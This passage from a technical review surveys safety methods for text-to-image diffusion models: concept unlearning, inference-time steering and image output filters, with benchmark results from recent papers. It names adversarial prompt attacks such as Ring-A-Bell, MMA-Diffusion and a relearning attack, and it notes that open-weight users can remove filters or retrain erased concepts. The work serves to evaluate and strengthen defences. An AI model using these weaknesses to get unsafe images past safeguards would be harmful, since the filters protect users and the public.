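Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Developers now often release few-step models, which are trained to imitate a slower teacher model but generate an image in one to four steps instead of dozens. In October 2026, Ziv and Sharif published a comparison of few-step models with their teachers, before and after unlearning.

The researchers generated five images for each of 1,000 sexually explicit prompts from the NSFW-56k dataset, which they used because they found I2P too mild. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its fast version, Turbo, and FLUX Dev with FLUX SCFM, a fast version they trained themselves. They also tested FLUX Schnell, a popular fast model whose developer hasn't said which teacher model it learned from.

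The fast versions were less safe from the start. NudeNet flagged 24.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32.3% from Turbo. For FLUX, it flagged 25.6% of images from the original model and 32.8% from the fast version. New unsafe training data is unlikely to have caused the increase in FLUX SCFM, because Ziv and Sharif had removed images with high scores for sexual content from its training dataset.

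Unlearning helped the fast models less. ESD lowered the rate of flagged images to 8.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but only to 15.0% on Turbo. EraseAnything, a 2025 method designed for flow-matching models, lowered it to 14.8% on Large and 29.9% on Turbo, which is hardly better than no defence. UCE did little even for the slow models, and FLUX Dev still produced flagged images 21.1% of the time.

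Ziv and Sharif measured the signals from training for speed and training for safety during the early part of training and found little direct conflict between them. The two were almost perpendicular, with average cosine similarities within 0.016 of zero. They did find two other problems. First, Turbo and Schnell react roughly two to five times as strongly as the slower models to small changes in their inputs or weights, which makes any later edit more delicate. Second, the direction that ESD pushes against is distorted. Training for speed builds guidance into the prompted prediction but never directly trains the unprompted one, so the difference between them no longer isolates the concept. For "nudity", the direction in FLUX Schnell had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the one in FLUX Dev, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Ziv and Sharif present this as a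 diagnosis and don't claim a full causal explanation.

DICE keeps the ESD loss but changes the training conditions. On a few-step model, ESD trains mostly on very noisy images, where the distortion is worst, so DICE spreads its training evenly over all noise levels. It also penalises attention to the erased word and any drift from what the few-step model predicted before the edit.

The hardest tests used adversarial prompts. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet flagged 84.7% of images from undefended FLUX Schnell. ESD lowered this to 70.4%, UCE to 70.2% and DICE to 31.9%. With DICE, the rate was 22.4% on FLUX SCFM and 12.3% on Turbo, and under UnlearnDiffAtk it ranged from 26.5% to 50.0% across the three models. DICE had the lowest rate in all these comparisons, though its inventors ran them. Even so, nearly a third of Ring-A-Bell prompts still got through on Schnell, which leaves a lot for later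 layers to catch. ESD's results ranged from 19.5% on Turbo to 70.4% on Schnell, so a method's result on one fast model is not a reliable guide to its result on another.

### One model, two very different rates

Ziv and Sharif checked the same images with both NudeNet and SD-Checker, Stable Diffusion's own filter. For each detector, they also report a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as unsafe if the detector flags any of the five images. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

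| Method | NudeNet, per image | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker, per image | SD-Checker, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| ESD | 15.0% | 37.0% | 56.9% | 82.1% |
| DICE | 3.2% | 12.3% | 43.1% | 75.3% |

DICE removes nine-tenths of the unsafe images as measured by NudeNet, but about a third as measured by SD-Checker. SD-Checker still finds at least one unsafe image in five tries for three-quarters of the prompts. At least 39.8% of the images must have triggered SD-Checker but not NudeNet.

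NudeNet, as Ziv and Sharif used it, flags an image only if it finds one of five kinds of exposed body part. SD-Checker classifies the image as a whole, so it may flag a suggestive picture of a clothed person. DICE may have turned explicit images into suggestive ones, an improvement that SD-Checker would mostly not detect. Alternatively, NudeNet may miss some explicit images, perhaps because unlearning has distorted them. Only human raters could settle this, and Ziv and Sharif used none because they would have had to show them explicit material.

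They describe the two detectors as mutually consistent, and both give DICE the lowest rate of any unlearning method on Turbo. But the detectors don't always rank methods the same way. On FLUX Schnell, EraseAnything scores as safer than ESD under NudeNet (16.1% against 17.9%) but less safe under SD-Checker (52.6% against 47.1%).

The any-of-five columns also show that unsafe images cluster on certain prompts. If every image from undefended Turbo had the same 32.3% chance of being flagged by NudeNet, about 86% of prompts would produce at least one flagged image in five. The actual figure is 58.7%. With DICE, the same calculation gives 15.2%, and the actual figure is 12.3%. Someone who makes the same request five times therefore gets at least one unsafe picture from the defended model about one time in eight, even by the more lenient count.

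### When anyone can download the weights

Unlearning matters most for open weights, because users can delete the filter and any steering code. They also control ordinary settings, such as the number of steps. When Ziv and Sharif cut the steps from 50 to 16 on a version of FLUX Dev defended with EraseAnything, NudeNet's detection rate rose from 8.2% to 10.0%.

Users can also train the model further. Many do so for innocent reasons, such as teaching it a new style, but others may want the erased content back. If unlearning has only disconnected a concept from its name, further training should be able to reconnect them fairly easily, because the model doesn't have to learn the concept from scratch. Ziv and Sharif cite a 2025 method, meta-unlearning, that aims to stop models relearning what they have unlearned.

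Ziv and Sharif tried an attack of this kind, called ReFlux, on few-step models, but it did not meaningfully raise the rate of unsafe images. They don't treat this as proof that the erasure is permanent. ReFlux works much like an unlearning method in reverse, and they suspect that it fails on few-step models for the same reasons that unlearning does. The attack might still work on slower models.

Another of their experiments hints at the effect of innocent retraining. They erased nudity from FLUX Dev with EraseAnything, then trained a fast version of the cleaned model, which turned out less safe than the cleaned model itself. Some of the decline may come from the fast version using fewer steps rather than from the concept returning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relearned. Either way, a developer who cleans a model and then speeds it up has to test it again.

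### Keeping unsafe concepts separate from the start

Developers could avoid having to remove unsafe concepts by never training on unsafe images, but the model would then miss whatever else it could learn from them. A photograph of a rifle on a beach, for example, also contains information about light, sand and metal. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose training on everything while directing knowledge of restricted concepts into a part of the network that developers can detach.

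During training, a language model splits the caption of each unsafe image into a part that names the restricted concept ("an assault rifle") and a part that describes the rest ("a dark object resting on sand"). Each part goes to its own attention branch, and the network adds the two results. After training, the developer discards the unsafe branch and keeps the shared one.

The larger experiment used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images, roughly 38% of which were marked as restricted. The 11 restricted categories included weapons, protected characters, children and five harmless concepts. When prompts explicitly asked for a restricted concept, a model trained normally on all the data produced it 56.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the Pristine model and 5.9% for a model that had never trained on the restricted images. On a test of how well models follow safe prompts,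 full training scored 84.2, Pristine 82.3 and training on safe data only 79.3. Pristine therefore achieved most of the safety of training on filtered data, with a smaller loss in prompt following.

In a smaller experiment, Sundara Rajan and colleagues compared Pristine directly with an unlearning method, UCE. They treated ImageNet's 131 dog classes as safe and the other 869 as unsafe, so "unsafe" here includes harmless objects such as garbage trucks. When asked for an unsafe class, UCE produced it 7% of the time and Pristine 0%. UCE's pictures of dogs also matched their prompts much less well, scoring 0.31 against 0.63, which shows that hundreds of simultaneous edits can degrade a model's safe outputs. When prompts described an unsafe class without naming it, the class appeared in 2.8% of Pristine's images and 32.3% of the fully trained model's.

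These results don't yet show that the method would protect an open model. The language model also splits prompts when someone generates a picture, so some of the suppression may come from removing the restricted words from the request. Someone running the weights at home could skip that step. Sundara Rajan and colleagues didn't report a test of retraining the model to restore the missing branch, and they had no nudity category. The approach also works only for concepts that developers know about before an expensive training run. The researchers still recommend unlearning for anything identified later.

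### What unlearning leaves over

Of the requests that still work after unlearning, the best documented are those that describe or imply the concept without naming it. Park and colleagues note that a model which has unlearned "nudity" may still respond to "naked", "erotic" or "sexual". Developers can add those words to the list of terms to unlearn, but they can't add every description that leads to the same picture. In Yin and colleagues' test, 14% of the I2P nudity prompts got past ESD even without an attack. Methods that learn from pictures or search for adversarial embeddings should let fewer of these requests through, and AdvUnlearn's figures support this.

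Related concepts that weren't listed for erasure are harder to deal with, because erasing more widely causes damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned Van Gogh should also lose Edvard Munch, and they think current methods can't control this either way. For unsafe content, the developer has to decide whether medical drawings and classical statues count as nudity. A narrow definition leaves similar unsafe pictures in the model, but broadening it also removes harmless ones.

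Violence has no single look, and Park and colleagues found it difficult to unlearn as one concept. They instead trained four separate sets of weights, for blood, suffering, guns and horror, and merged them. The merged weights cover other kinds of violence only by chance. In Ziv and Sharif's tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the detector flagged 56.4% of images from violent prompts with no defence, 51.5% with ESD and 22.2% with DICE. For "illegal activity", an even broader category, Yin and colleagues' S-GRACE cut the rate of such content from 38% to 12% on ordinary prompts, but adversarial prompts still succeeded 66% to 73% of the time.

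Some categories lack a usable training set. DUO needs a safe version of every unsafe picture. This is feasible for nudity, because the clothing can change while the rest of the picture stays the same. But a fabricated picture of a politician taking a bribe may show only two people and an envelope. The harm comes from who the people are and from viewers believing it happened, so there is no visual feature for unlearning to remove. Ziv and Sharif list deepfakes and political manipulation among the harms they haven't tested.

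## Concept editing alone: what steering during generation misses

Concept editing leaves everything the model has learned in place, so safety depends on a correction during each generation. The method has to detect that an image is becoming unsafe, then steer it in a direction that removes the unsafe part. Either step can fail, and most designs base both on a list of words that someone wrote in advance.

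### One unsafe text for every prompt

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) describes unsafe content in a single text of 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "theft". At each step, it takes the prompt's effect on the noise prediction, subtracts the unsafe text's effect multiplied by a weight $\mu$, and then multiplies the result by the guidance scale. The weight grows with the gap between the prompted and unsafe predictions, up to 1, and a threshold determines which parts of the picture it applies to.

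Suppose the model predicts 0.20 for some element with no prompt, 0.25 with the user's prompt and 0.30 with the unsafe text. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 8 gives 0.60. With $\mu$ at its cap, SLD gives 0.20 + 8 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.20, so the correction more than cancels the prompt's effect on that element.

Schramowski and colleagues offer four strengths of steering, which differ mainly in the threshold and in how many early steps they leave uncorrected. On the I2P prompts, the share of inappropriate images fell from 39% with no defence to 29% at the weak setting, 19% at medium, 13% at strong and 9% at maximum. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the strong setting puts it in something more like a dress. Even at maximum, the detectors still flagged 14% of images from the violence prompts and 6% from the sexual ones. Many of these may be false alarms, since the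 detectors wrongly flag harmless images at about the same rate.

The remaining failures cluster on certain prompts. At the maximum setting, a user who tries 25 I2P prompts should still expect at least one batch in which 60% of the images are inappropriate, compared with 96% without SLD. Steering only slightly reduced the quality of harmless images. FID, a standard measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images, worsened from 14.4 to 18.8, but users in a study rated the steered image at least as good as the original about 60% of the time.

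### Taking the unsafe part out of the words

SAFREE edits the prompt's embeddings. Its inventors, Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, first embed a list of unsafe phrases and stack the results as the columns of a matrix $C$. The columns span a subspace, which is meant to contain whatever the phrases have in common with other ways of saying the same thing. The matrix

$$P_C=C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

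picks out the part of any embedding that lies inside that subspace, and $I-P_C$ picks out the rest.

SAFREE looks for the words responsible for unsafe content by leaving out each word in turn, averaging the embeddings of the others and measuring how far that average lies from the subspace. If the distance is more than 1% above the average distance for the other words, the omitted word was probably pulling the prompt towards the unsafe phrases. SAFREE replaces that word's embedding $p$ with $P_I(I-P_C)p$, where $P_I$ keeps the result within the space spanned by the prompt's own words so that the model can still interpret it.

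If the unsafe subspace were the horizontal axis of a plane, $I-P_C$ would move a word at (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), removing only the component it shares with the unsafe phrases. SAFREE uses the edited prompt for only some of the denoising steps, with more steps when the edit is large. It also weakens image features linked to the flagged words.

Anyone can change the list without retraining the model. Yoon and colleagues give the example of people with post-traumatic stress disorder, who might want to exclude skyscrapers or deep-sea scenes. Across five prompt sets, the researchers report 22% less unsafe content than other training-free methods. But a service that wants to protect against every kind of harm has to decide how much to put on the list, and a longer list removes more of the space that also represents the meanings of harmless words.

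### How wide the unsafe region has to be

*Keep It CALM* tested whether any fixed list could work well for all harms. The study used the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which represents each term as a point in 768 dimensions. A language model wrote 30 unsafe terms for each of the seven I2P categories, 210 in total, along with lists of harmless terms for comparison.

The seven unsafe categories, which include hate, nudity and theft, don't appear to share the compact feature that a fixed subspace would need to work. The researchers estimated a subspace for each category and measured how much each pair overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.028 for the unsafe categories, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless ones such as food and animals. Groups of dog breeds, which are related, overlapped by 0.076. The estimates also changed with the terms used to make them,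 so a subspace partly depends on who chose the terms.

In a more direct test, the researchers built a subspace from six of the seven categories and checked how much of the seventh it captured. Coverage of the seventh was uneven and stayed well below coverage of the other six. Adding dimensions to the subspace didn't close the gap.

They also calculated each set's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions needed to describe it:

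$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction $j$. If the variation is spread evenly over $k$ directions, the effective rank is $k$. It was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. These figures don't quite fit, because under this definition seven sets of rank 22 can have a combined rank of at most about 160. The 210 terms can span at most 210 directions, so either 160 or 187 would mean that nearly every term adds something new, and that removing them all would delete at least a fifth of the encoder's 768 dimensions.

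Harmless meanings occupy some of those dimensions too. The researchers trained a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary through the space, to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of unsafe terms it hadn't seen in training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms. It also wrongly flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects (combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery). Projecting embeddings out of the pooled unsafe subspace also disturbed the neighbouring terms more than the general ones, and the damage grew as the subspace got wider. The disturbance followed the same order in two other text encoders.

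A narrow unsafe direction therefore misses whole categories of harm, while a broad one interferes with requests about medicine, history or sport. *Keep It CALM* calls this the coverage–selectivity trade-off. Some of the trade-off comes from language rather than from the encoder. The study lists "bleeding" as unsafe under self-harm and as harmless under medical emergencies, so no boundary can classify both entries correctly. The unsafe list also includes "depression", which many harmless requests might mention.

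The analysis covers isolated terms and short phrases, but the average I2P prompt is about 20 tokens long, and its other words can determine what "bleeding" means. The analysis also stops at the text encoder, and the geometry doesn't show whether a shifted embedding for "surgery" would produce a ruined picture of an operating theatre or one that looks normal. It describes SAFREE's projection directly but SLD only by analogy, because SLD works on noise predictions.

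In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used SLD to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from different unsafe texts and counted the harmful images it generated.

| SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| The matching category | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from the matching category almost eliminated sexual images, but steering away from all seven categories at once left nearly half the images harmful. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to cancellation, in which different harms need corrections in different directions and a combined correction keeps only part of each. For example, if seven equally strong corrections were at right angles to one another, their average would contain only a seventh of each. Steering away from hate made sexual images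 slightly more common than they were without steering.

The loss from pooling seems to depend on the prompts. It was much smaller for violent prompts, and Schramowski and colleagues got good results on I2P's milder sexual prompts with their pooled text. The table also shows only one side of the trade-off, since it doesn't report how often harmless requests were damaged.

### Corrections that depend on the prompt

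Instead of applying one correction to every prompt, Xiang and colleagues' CASG chooses a correction as the image develops. At each step, it compares the image with each harmful category and steers away only from the closest match. They report harmful rates up to 15.4% lower than those of existing methods. *Keep It CALM*, a paper from a rival group, reports less consistent results. In its tests on Ring-A-Bell prompts, adding CASG to SLD cut the attack success rate from 64.6% to 48.1%, but adding it to SAFREE raised the rate from 27.8% to 72.2%.

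CALM replaces the list of unsafe terms with pairs that match an unsafe term to a harmless neighbour, such as "overdose" to "medicine" or "shooting" to "photography". Each pair specifies both the meaning to move away from and the one to move towards. CALM first checks whether the prompt is closer to the unsafe or the harmless term in each pair, then activates up to three categories in which the unsafe term is closer. If no category qualifies, it does nothing.

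For each active category $c$, CALM averages the differences between unsafe and harmless members to get a direction $q_c$ of length 1. It then edits only the words that lie on the unsafe side. When a word's embedding $h$ violates a single category, the edit is

$$h^{*}=h-\big(q_c^{T}h+0.05\,\|h\|\big)\,q_c$$

A word vector of length 1 that leans 0.30 towards the unsafe side moves back by 0.35 and ends up just across the boundary. CALM uses the shortest move that gets it there, to try to preserve the rest of the word's meaning. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, CALM also subtracts any part of the prompt's guidance that points in an active unsafe direction.

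SafeRedir, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, describe as unlearning even though it leaves the image model's weights alone, adds a small trained network. At each step the network reads the prompt's embedding, the half-finished picture and the step number. If it judges the combination unsafe, it changes the embedding $p$ to

$$\hat p=p+\alpha\,\tilde\Delta\,\|p\|$$

where $\tilde\Delta$ is the direction towards a safe version of the prompt, limited to the words that need changing, and $\alpha$ is the size of the move. The network learned these from pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe concept.

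Detection improved when the detector used the image as well as the text. On MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts, a text-only detector detected the danger at 51.7% of steps, compared with 74.7% for the full detector, which used all three inputs. One correct detection is enough to trigger a correction, and the full detector made at least one in 99.6% of cases, compared with 93.5% for the text-only version.

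*DSS* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes dynamic semantic steering, which looks for harmless prompts near the edge of the cluster formed by descriptions of a sensitive concept, then moves the model's internal features towards them. It acts only when the cross-attention features show that the concept is emerging in the picture. The method removed 99.4% of painting styles and 97.3% of objects, but only 85.1% of sexual content.

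In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) split each harm into families, such as blood, brutal acts and weapons for violence. They give each family unsafe keywords, example images and safe alternatives. The method then matches regions of the picture to these families and steers each region towards its own safe alternative.

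### Results against the baselines

The table shows how often nudity prompts succeeded in *Keep It CALM*'s main comparison, which used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted successes with NudeNet. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents Safe Text embedding Guidance, which adjusts the text embedding according to a safety score for the predicted final image. UCE is an unlearning method. The last column gives FID on 10,000 everyday scenes; lower is better.

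| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.7% | 80.2% | 96.2% | 24.5 |
| UCE | 11.4% | 26.5% | 41.4% | 25.3 |
| SLD | 64.6% | 69.0% | 93.6% | 28.9 |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance | 45.6% | 53.5% | 84.6% | 21.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 28.4% | 60.3% | 26.4 |
| CALM | 7.6% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 24.7 |

SLD did almost nothing against MMA-Diffusion. CALM did best on all three sets, although SAFREE equalled it on Ring-A-Bell when combined with a second steering method. CALM barely changed the quality of ordinary pictures, and it takes 7.7 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 for the undefended model. According to the study's own analysis, the requests CALM is most at risk of damaging are harmless ones near the boundary, such as medical prompts, but the study gives only example pictures for these and no failure rate.

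Protection was weaker in places on newer models. On FLUX.1, CALM reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 73.4% to 43.0%, while SAFREE reduced it only to 72.2%. The word list also matters. When two other language models wrote the pairs, CALM's rate on MMA-Diffusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.3%.

Tests on other harms also show that a method can block nudity well and still miss much else. On ViSU, a prompt set with 20 categories of harm, SAFREE plus the second method let through only 3.7% of the sexual prompts, close to CALM's 3.1%. But across all 20 categories, an AI judge found 23.0% of that combination's images unsafe, compared with 32.0% with no defence, 18.0% for SLD and 11.5% for CALM. The figure for Safe-CLIP was 9.0%, but its developers had trained it on ViSU data. Each of these all-category figures comes from only 200 images, so CALM's lead over SLD could be chance.

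Liu and colleagues compared SafeRedir mostly with unlearning methods. The first three columns of figures show how often nudity got through. The last shows the share of images that still contained a person when the prompt asked for one, which was 96.6% for the original model.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Person still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.5% | 5.9% | 56.3% | 79.0% |
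| UCE | 8.9% | 38.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.9% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 77.3% |
| SafeRedir | 0.7% | 1.7% | 9.4% | 95.6% |

SafeRedir resists attack nearly as well as AdvUnlearn, loses far less of the requested picture, and adds less than 1.5% to generation time. Liu and colleagues also tested an attack designed to fool SafeRedir's detector while bringing back the nudity, which succeeded at most 7.8% of the time. The ordinary attack succeeded slightly more often, at 9.4%, so the adapted one was probably not very strong, and a better one might succeed more often.

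The reported success rates on MMA-Diffusion, 1.7% against SafeRedir and 18.2% against CALM, do not show that SafeRedir is ten times as good, because the two papers differ by a similar factor on ESD. *Keep It CALM* reports a 62.7% success rate against ESD on the same prompt set, while Liu and colleagues report 5.9%. A different detector, or a different version of ESD, could account for this gap. Comparisons within each paper's table are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two, but they still need an independent repeat because each team tested its own method and chose the settings and rivals.

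Kil and colleagues also doubt such figures because detectors like NudeNet often classify a picture as safe when the model has collapsed and produced meaningless noise. They propose using a vision-language model to sort results into four groups (safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant to the prompt), so that a ruined picture no longer counts as a success.

### Unlisted harms, and harm without a matching word

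Every method here starts from descriptions or examples of what to avoid, and protects against anything else only by chance. CALM acts only when a prompt is closer to one of its unsafe terms than to that term's harmless partner. None of its 210 unsafe terms refers to children, whereas SLD's much shorter text includes "child abuse". Neither covers fabricated scenes involving real people, and adding terms for them wouldn't help much, because such scenes have no distinctive look. SafeRedir needs training pairs for each new concept, and nudity is the only harm among the three concepts Liu and colleagues tested. The other two were churches and Van Gogh's style, which adversarial prompts brought back half the time.

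The other gap is that prompts with no unsafe words can still lead to unsafe pictures, as the I2P prompts show. SAFREE's projection removes the unsafe part of individual words, so it removes little when the unsafe meaning comes from a metaphor or a combination of innocent words. Conversely, Gong and colleagues point out that a sensitive word in the prompt doesn't always lead to sensitive content in the picture, and a method that reacts to the word will then alter a harmless image.

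Methods that examine the developing image should do better, and SLD's results on I2P suggest that they do. But when Liu and colleagues gave their detector only the partly generated image, its accuracy in the early steps was close to 50%, no better than guessing, because the image was still almost pure noise. By the time unsafe content is recognisable, much of the composition is in place, so removing that content takes a stronger correction.

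Example images only partly solve this. Kil and colleagues use them to find the unsafe regions of a picture when no word in the prompt signals unsafe content. But their method intervenes only when the generation matches a set of unsafe keywords closely enough, so if a metaphorical prompt doesn't produce a close enough match, the example images are never used.

Mixed content is difficult to correct even when a method detects it. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports that steering becomes less reliable once harmful and harmless meanings are entangled in a picture. The correction then often leaves some of the unsafe content behind or damages parts of the image the user could legitimately have requested. The paper proposes basing the correction on the current state of the picture instead of deriving it directly from one unsafe text.

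## Output filtering alone: what image checks miss

An output filter can block an unsafe image regardless of the prompt's wording, but only if its detector recognises the harm. Most detectors recognise fewer kinds of harm than a service's operators want to prevent.

### How image checks work

Stable Diffusion's own filter uses CLIP, which can embed pictures as well as text, to turn each picture into a vector $v$. It withholds the picture if, for any stored concept $c_i$,

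$$\cos(v,c_i)>\tau_i$$

The cosine measures how closely the two directions match, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that concept. Novello and colleagues count 17 stored concepts, while *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports 20, including "nude", "sex" and "porn".

Other classifiers learn from labelled pictures. NudeNet is a fairly small network trained from scratch on about 160,000 images. Q16 uses an unchanged CLIP model with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones, and assigns each new picture to the closer of the two. Both detectors were trained on real-world images, which can make them less reliable on generated ones.

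A vision-language model can read a written policy along with the picture and answer in words, so adding a category only requires editing the policy. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used one because NudeNet and Q16 couldn't handle categories like propaganda and copyright infringement. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, a list of ten categories and asked whether the picture contained any of them.

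The result of an image check can depend on how the policy is worded. When Qu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4V to classify pictures as safe or unsafe, it scored 0.61 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.71 when they added definitions and told it to forget its own. Checking 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost $20, which helps explain why researchers kept using the small classifiers.

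### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors score each picture, and the operator decides how high the score must be for the filter to block the picture. In this invented example, the filter checks 100 unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless ones.

| Block at or above | Unsafe pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked | Extra harmless pictures blocked per extra unsafe one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
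| 0.8 | 40 | 5 | – |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 60 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 200 | 23 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 halves the number of unsafe pictures missed and blocks few additional harmless ones. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 catches only six more unsafe pictures and blocks another 140 harmless ones. In real traffic, that last step would block even more harmless pictures for each unsafe one caught, because harmless pictures outnumber unsafe ones by far more than ten to one.

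The better choice between two detectors can also depend on whether a service worries more about missing unsafe images or about annoying users by flagging harmless ones. In Qu and colleagues' test, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%.

### Accuracy on generated images

Qu and colleagues collected 12,932 pictures by searching for unsafe keywords on the web and on Lexica, a site for AI-generated images. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures by hand. After dropping the unclear ones, the team tested eight detectors on the remaining 4,048 unsafe and 6,098 safe pictures.

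They report F1 scores, which combine recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are the scores on the AI-generated pictures for the older classifier with the widest coverage and for the best vision-language model they tested.

| Category | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Sexual | not covered | 0.83 |
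| Violence | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Illegal activity | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Harassment | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Deception | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Hate | 0.34 | 0.25 |

GPT-4V did better in every category here except hate. But F1 depends on the share of test pictures that are unsafe, so scores aren't strictly comparable across categories. The error rates and F1 scores for hate, taken over web and AI-generated pictures together, imply that only about one picture in six in that category was hateful. If half had been, the same error rates would have given both detectors an F1 of about 0.75, so part of the apparent weakness on hate comes from the mix of pictures. Some hateful pictures still got past both detectors, including a swastika tattoo and a well-known antisemitic meme.

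On sexual content, Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.83 for web pictures but 0.73 for AI-generated ones, and NudeNet's score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Qu and colleagues found many painterly nudes and many grids of small pictures among the misclassified images. They then took real photographs that the detectors had classified correctly and made versions with an increasingly strong oil-painting look, or split into larger and larger grids. The detectors generally did worse as the changes got stronger, although this test started from only 17 photographs. Qu and colleagues also showed that small, calculated changes to a picture's pixels can make most of these detectors misclassify it.

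GPT-4V is now an old model, but newer tests show the same gap between narrow classifiers and broader ones. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Stable Diffusion's filter matched their labels 59.0% of the time, a classifier trained on AI-generated pictures 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API 89.2%, which still leaves about 43 of the 400 images misclassified.

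The hardest recent test, *FVH-Bench*, uses pictures that don't look unsafe. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what they call functional visual harm, which comes from what a picture lets someone do. A forged record might show only text and a logo, and a diagram of a dangerous procedure might contain nothing gory. They tested detectors on 500 generated images that human reviewers confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of the same kinds.

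| Detector | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL with a general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, step by step | 80.4% | 0% |
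| GPT-5.4, step by step | 90.8% | 0% |

The detectors in the first six rows are all vision-language models adapted for safety checks, so the architecture alone isn't enough. Google's ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at nearly the same rate, so its verdict is useless for this kind of harm. General-purpose models with a policy covering the relevant risks did better than any of the specialised ones.

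Zhu and colleagues developed the step-by-step method themselves. For each of five ways a picture can serve a harmful purpose, the model checks separately whether the relevant content is present, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the picture supports it. It also checks for context that makes the picture harmless, such as a warning. With Qwen3-VL, this method raised recall from 49.8% to 80.4% on the same images, using an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one.

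That's a large gain, but the researchers built the method around the same five functions that define their test set, so it may do worse on harms they didn't think of. The zeros in the last column are also based on only 200 pictures, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%.

False-alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless pictures are tested. In this test, LlavaGuard had no false alarms and ImageGuard had a rate of 1.0%. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ran both on pictures generated from the I2P prompts and found rates of 16.9% and 37.7%, respectively. I2P prompts often produce pictures that are harmless but close to unsafe, whereas the harmless documents and diagrams in *FVH-Bench* look nothing like what these detectors were trained to block.

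People from different places may also disagree with a detector about what is harmful. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted generated images they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them safe in all three of its categories (violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content). It was best at detecting violent images and worst at detecting sexually explicit ones, which is surprising because older detectors tend to do best on sexually explicit images. Perhaps some participants applied a stricter standard than the model's training data did, though the overall figure doesn't show whether they did.

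### Stopping a picture halfway

Rejecting a finished picture wastes the computing used to generate it. Several recent methods, including *InGuard*, therefore check partway through generation, so they have to judge a picture that is still mostly noise.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, first turn the latent $z_t$ into a rough picture with a very simple decoder:

$$\hat{x}_t=Wz_t+b$$

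The decoder needs only about 100 pairs of latents and pictures for training, and it produces small, coarse but recognisable images. A filter then removes fine detail, which at this stage is mostly noise, and a classifier checks what is left. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on nearly finished pictures first and moved gradually to noisier ones. Each image generator needs its own decoder, but they all share one classifier.

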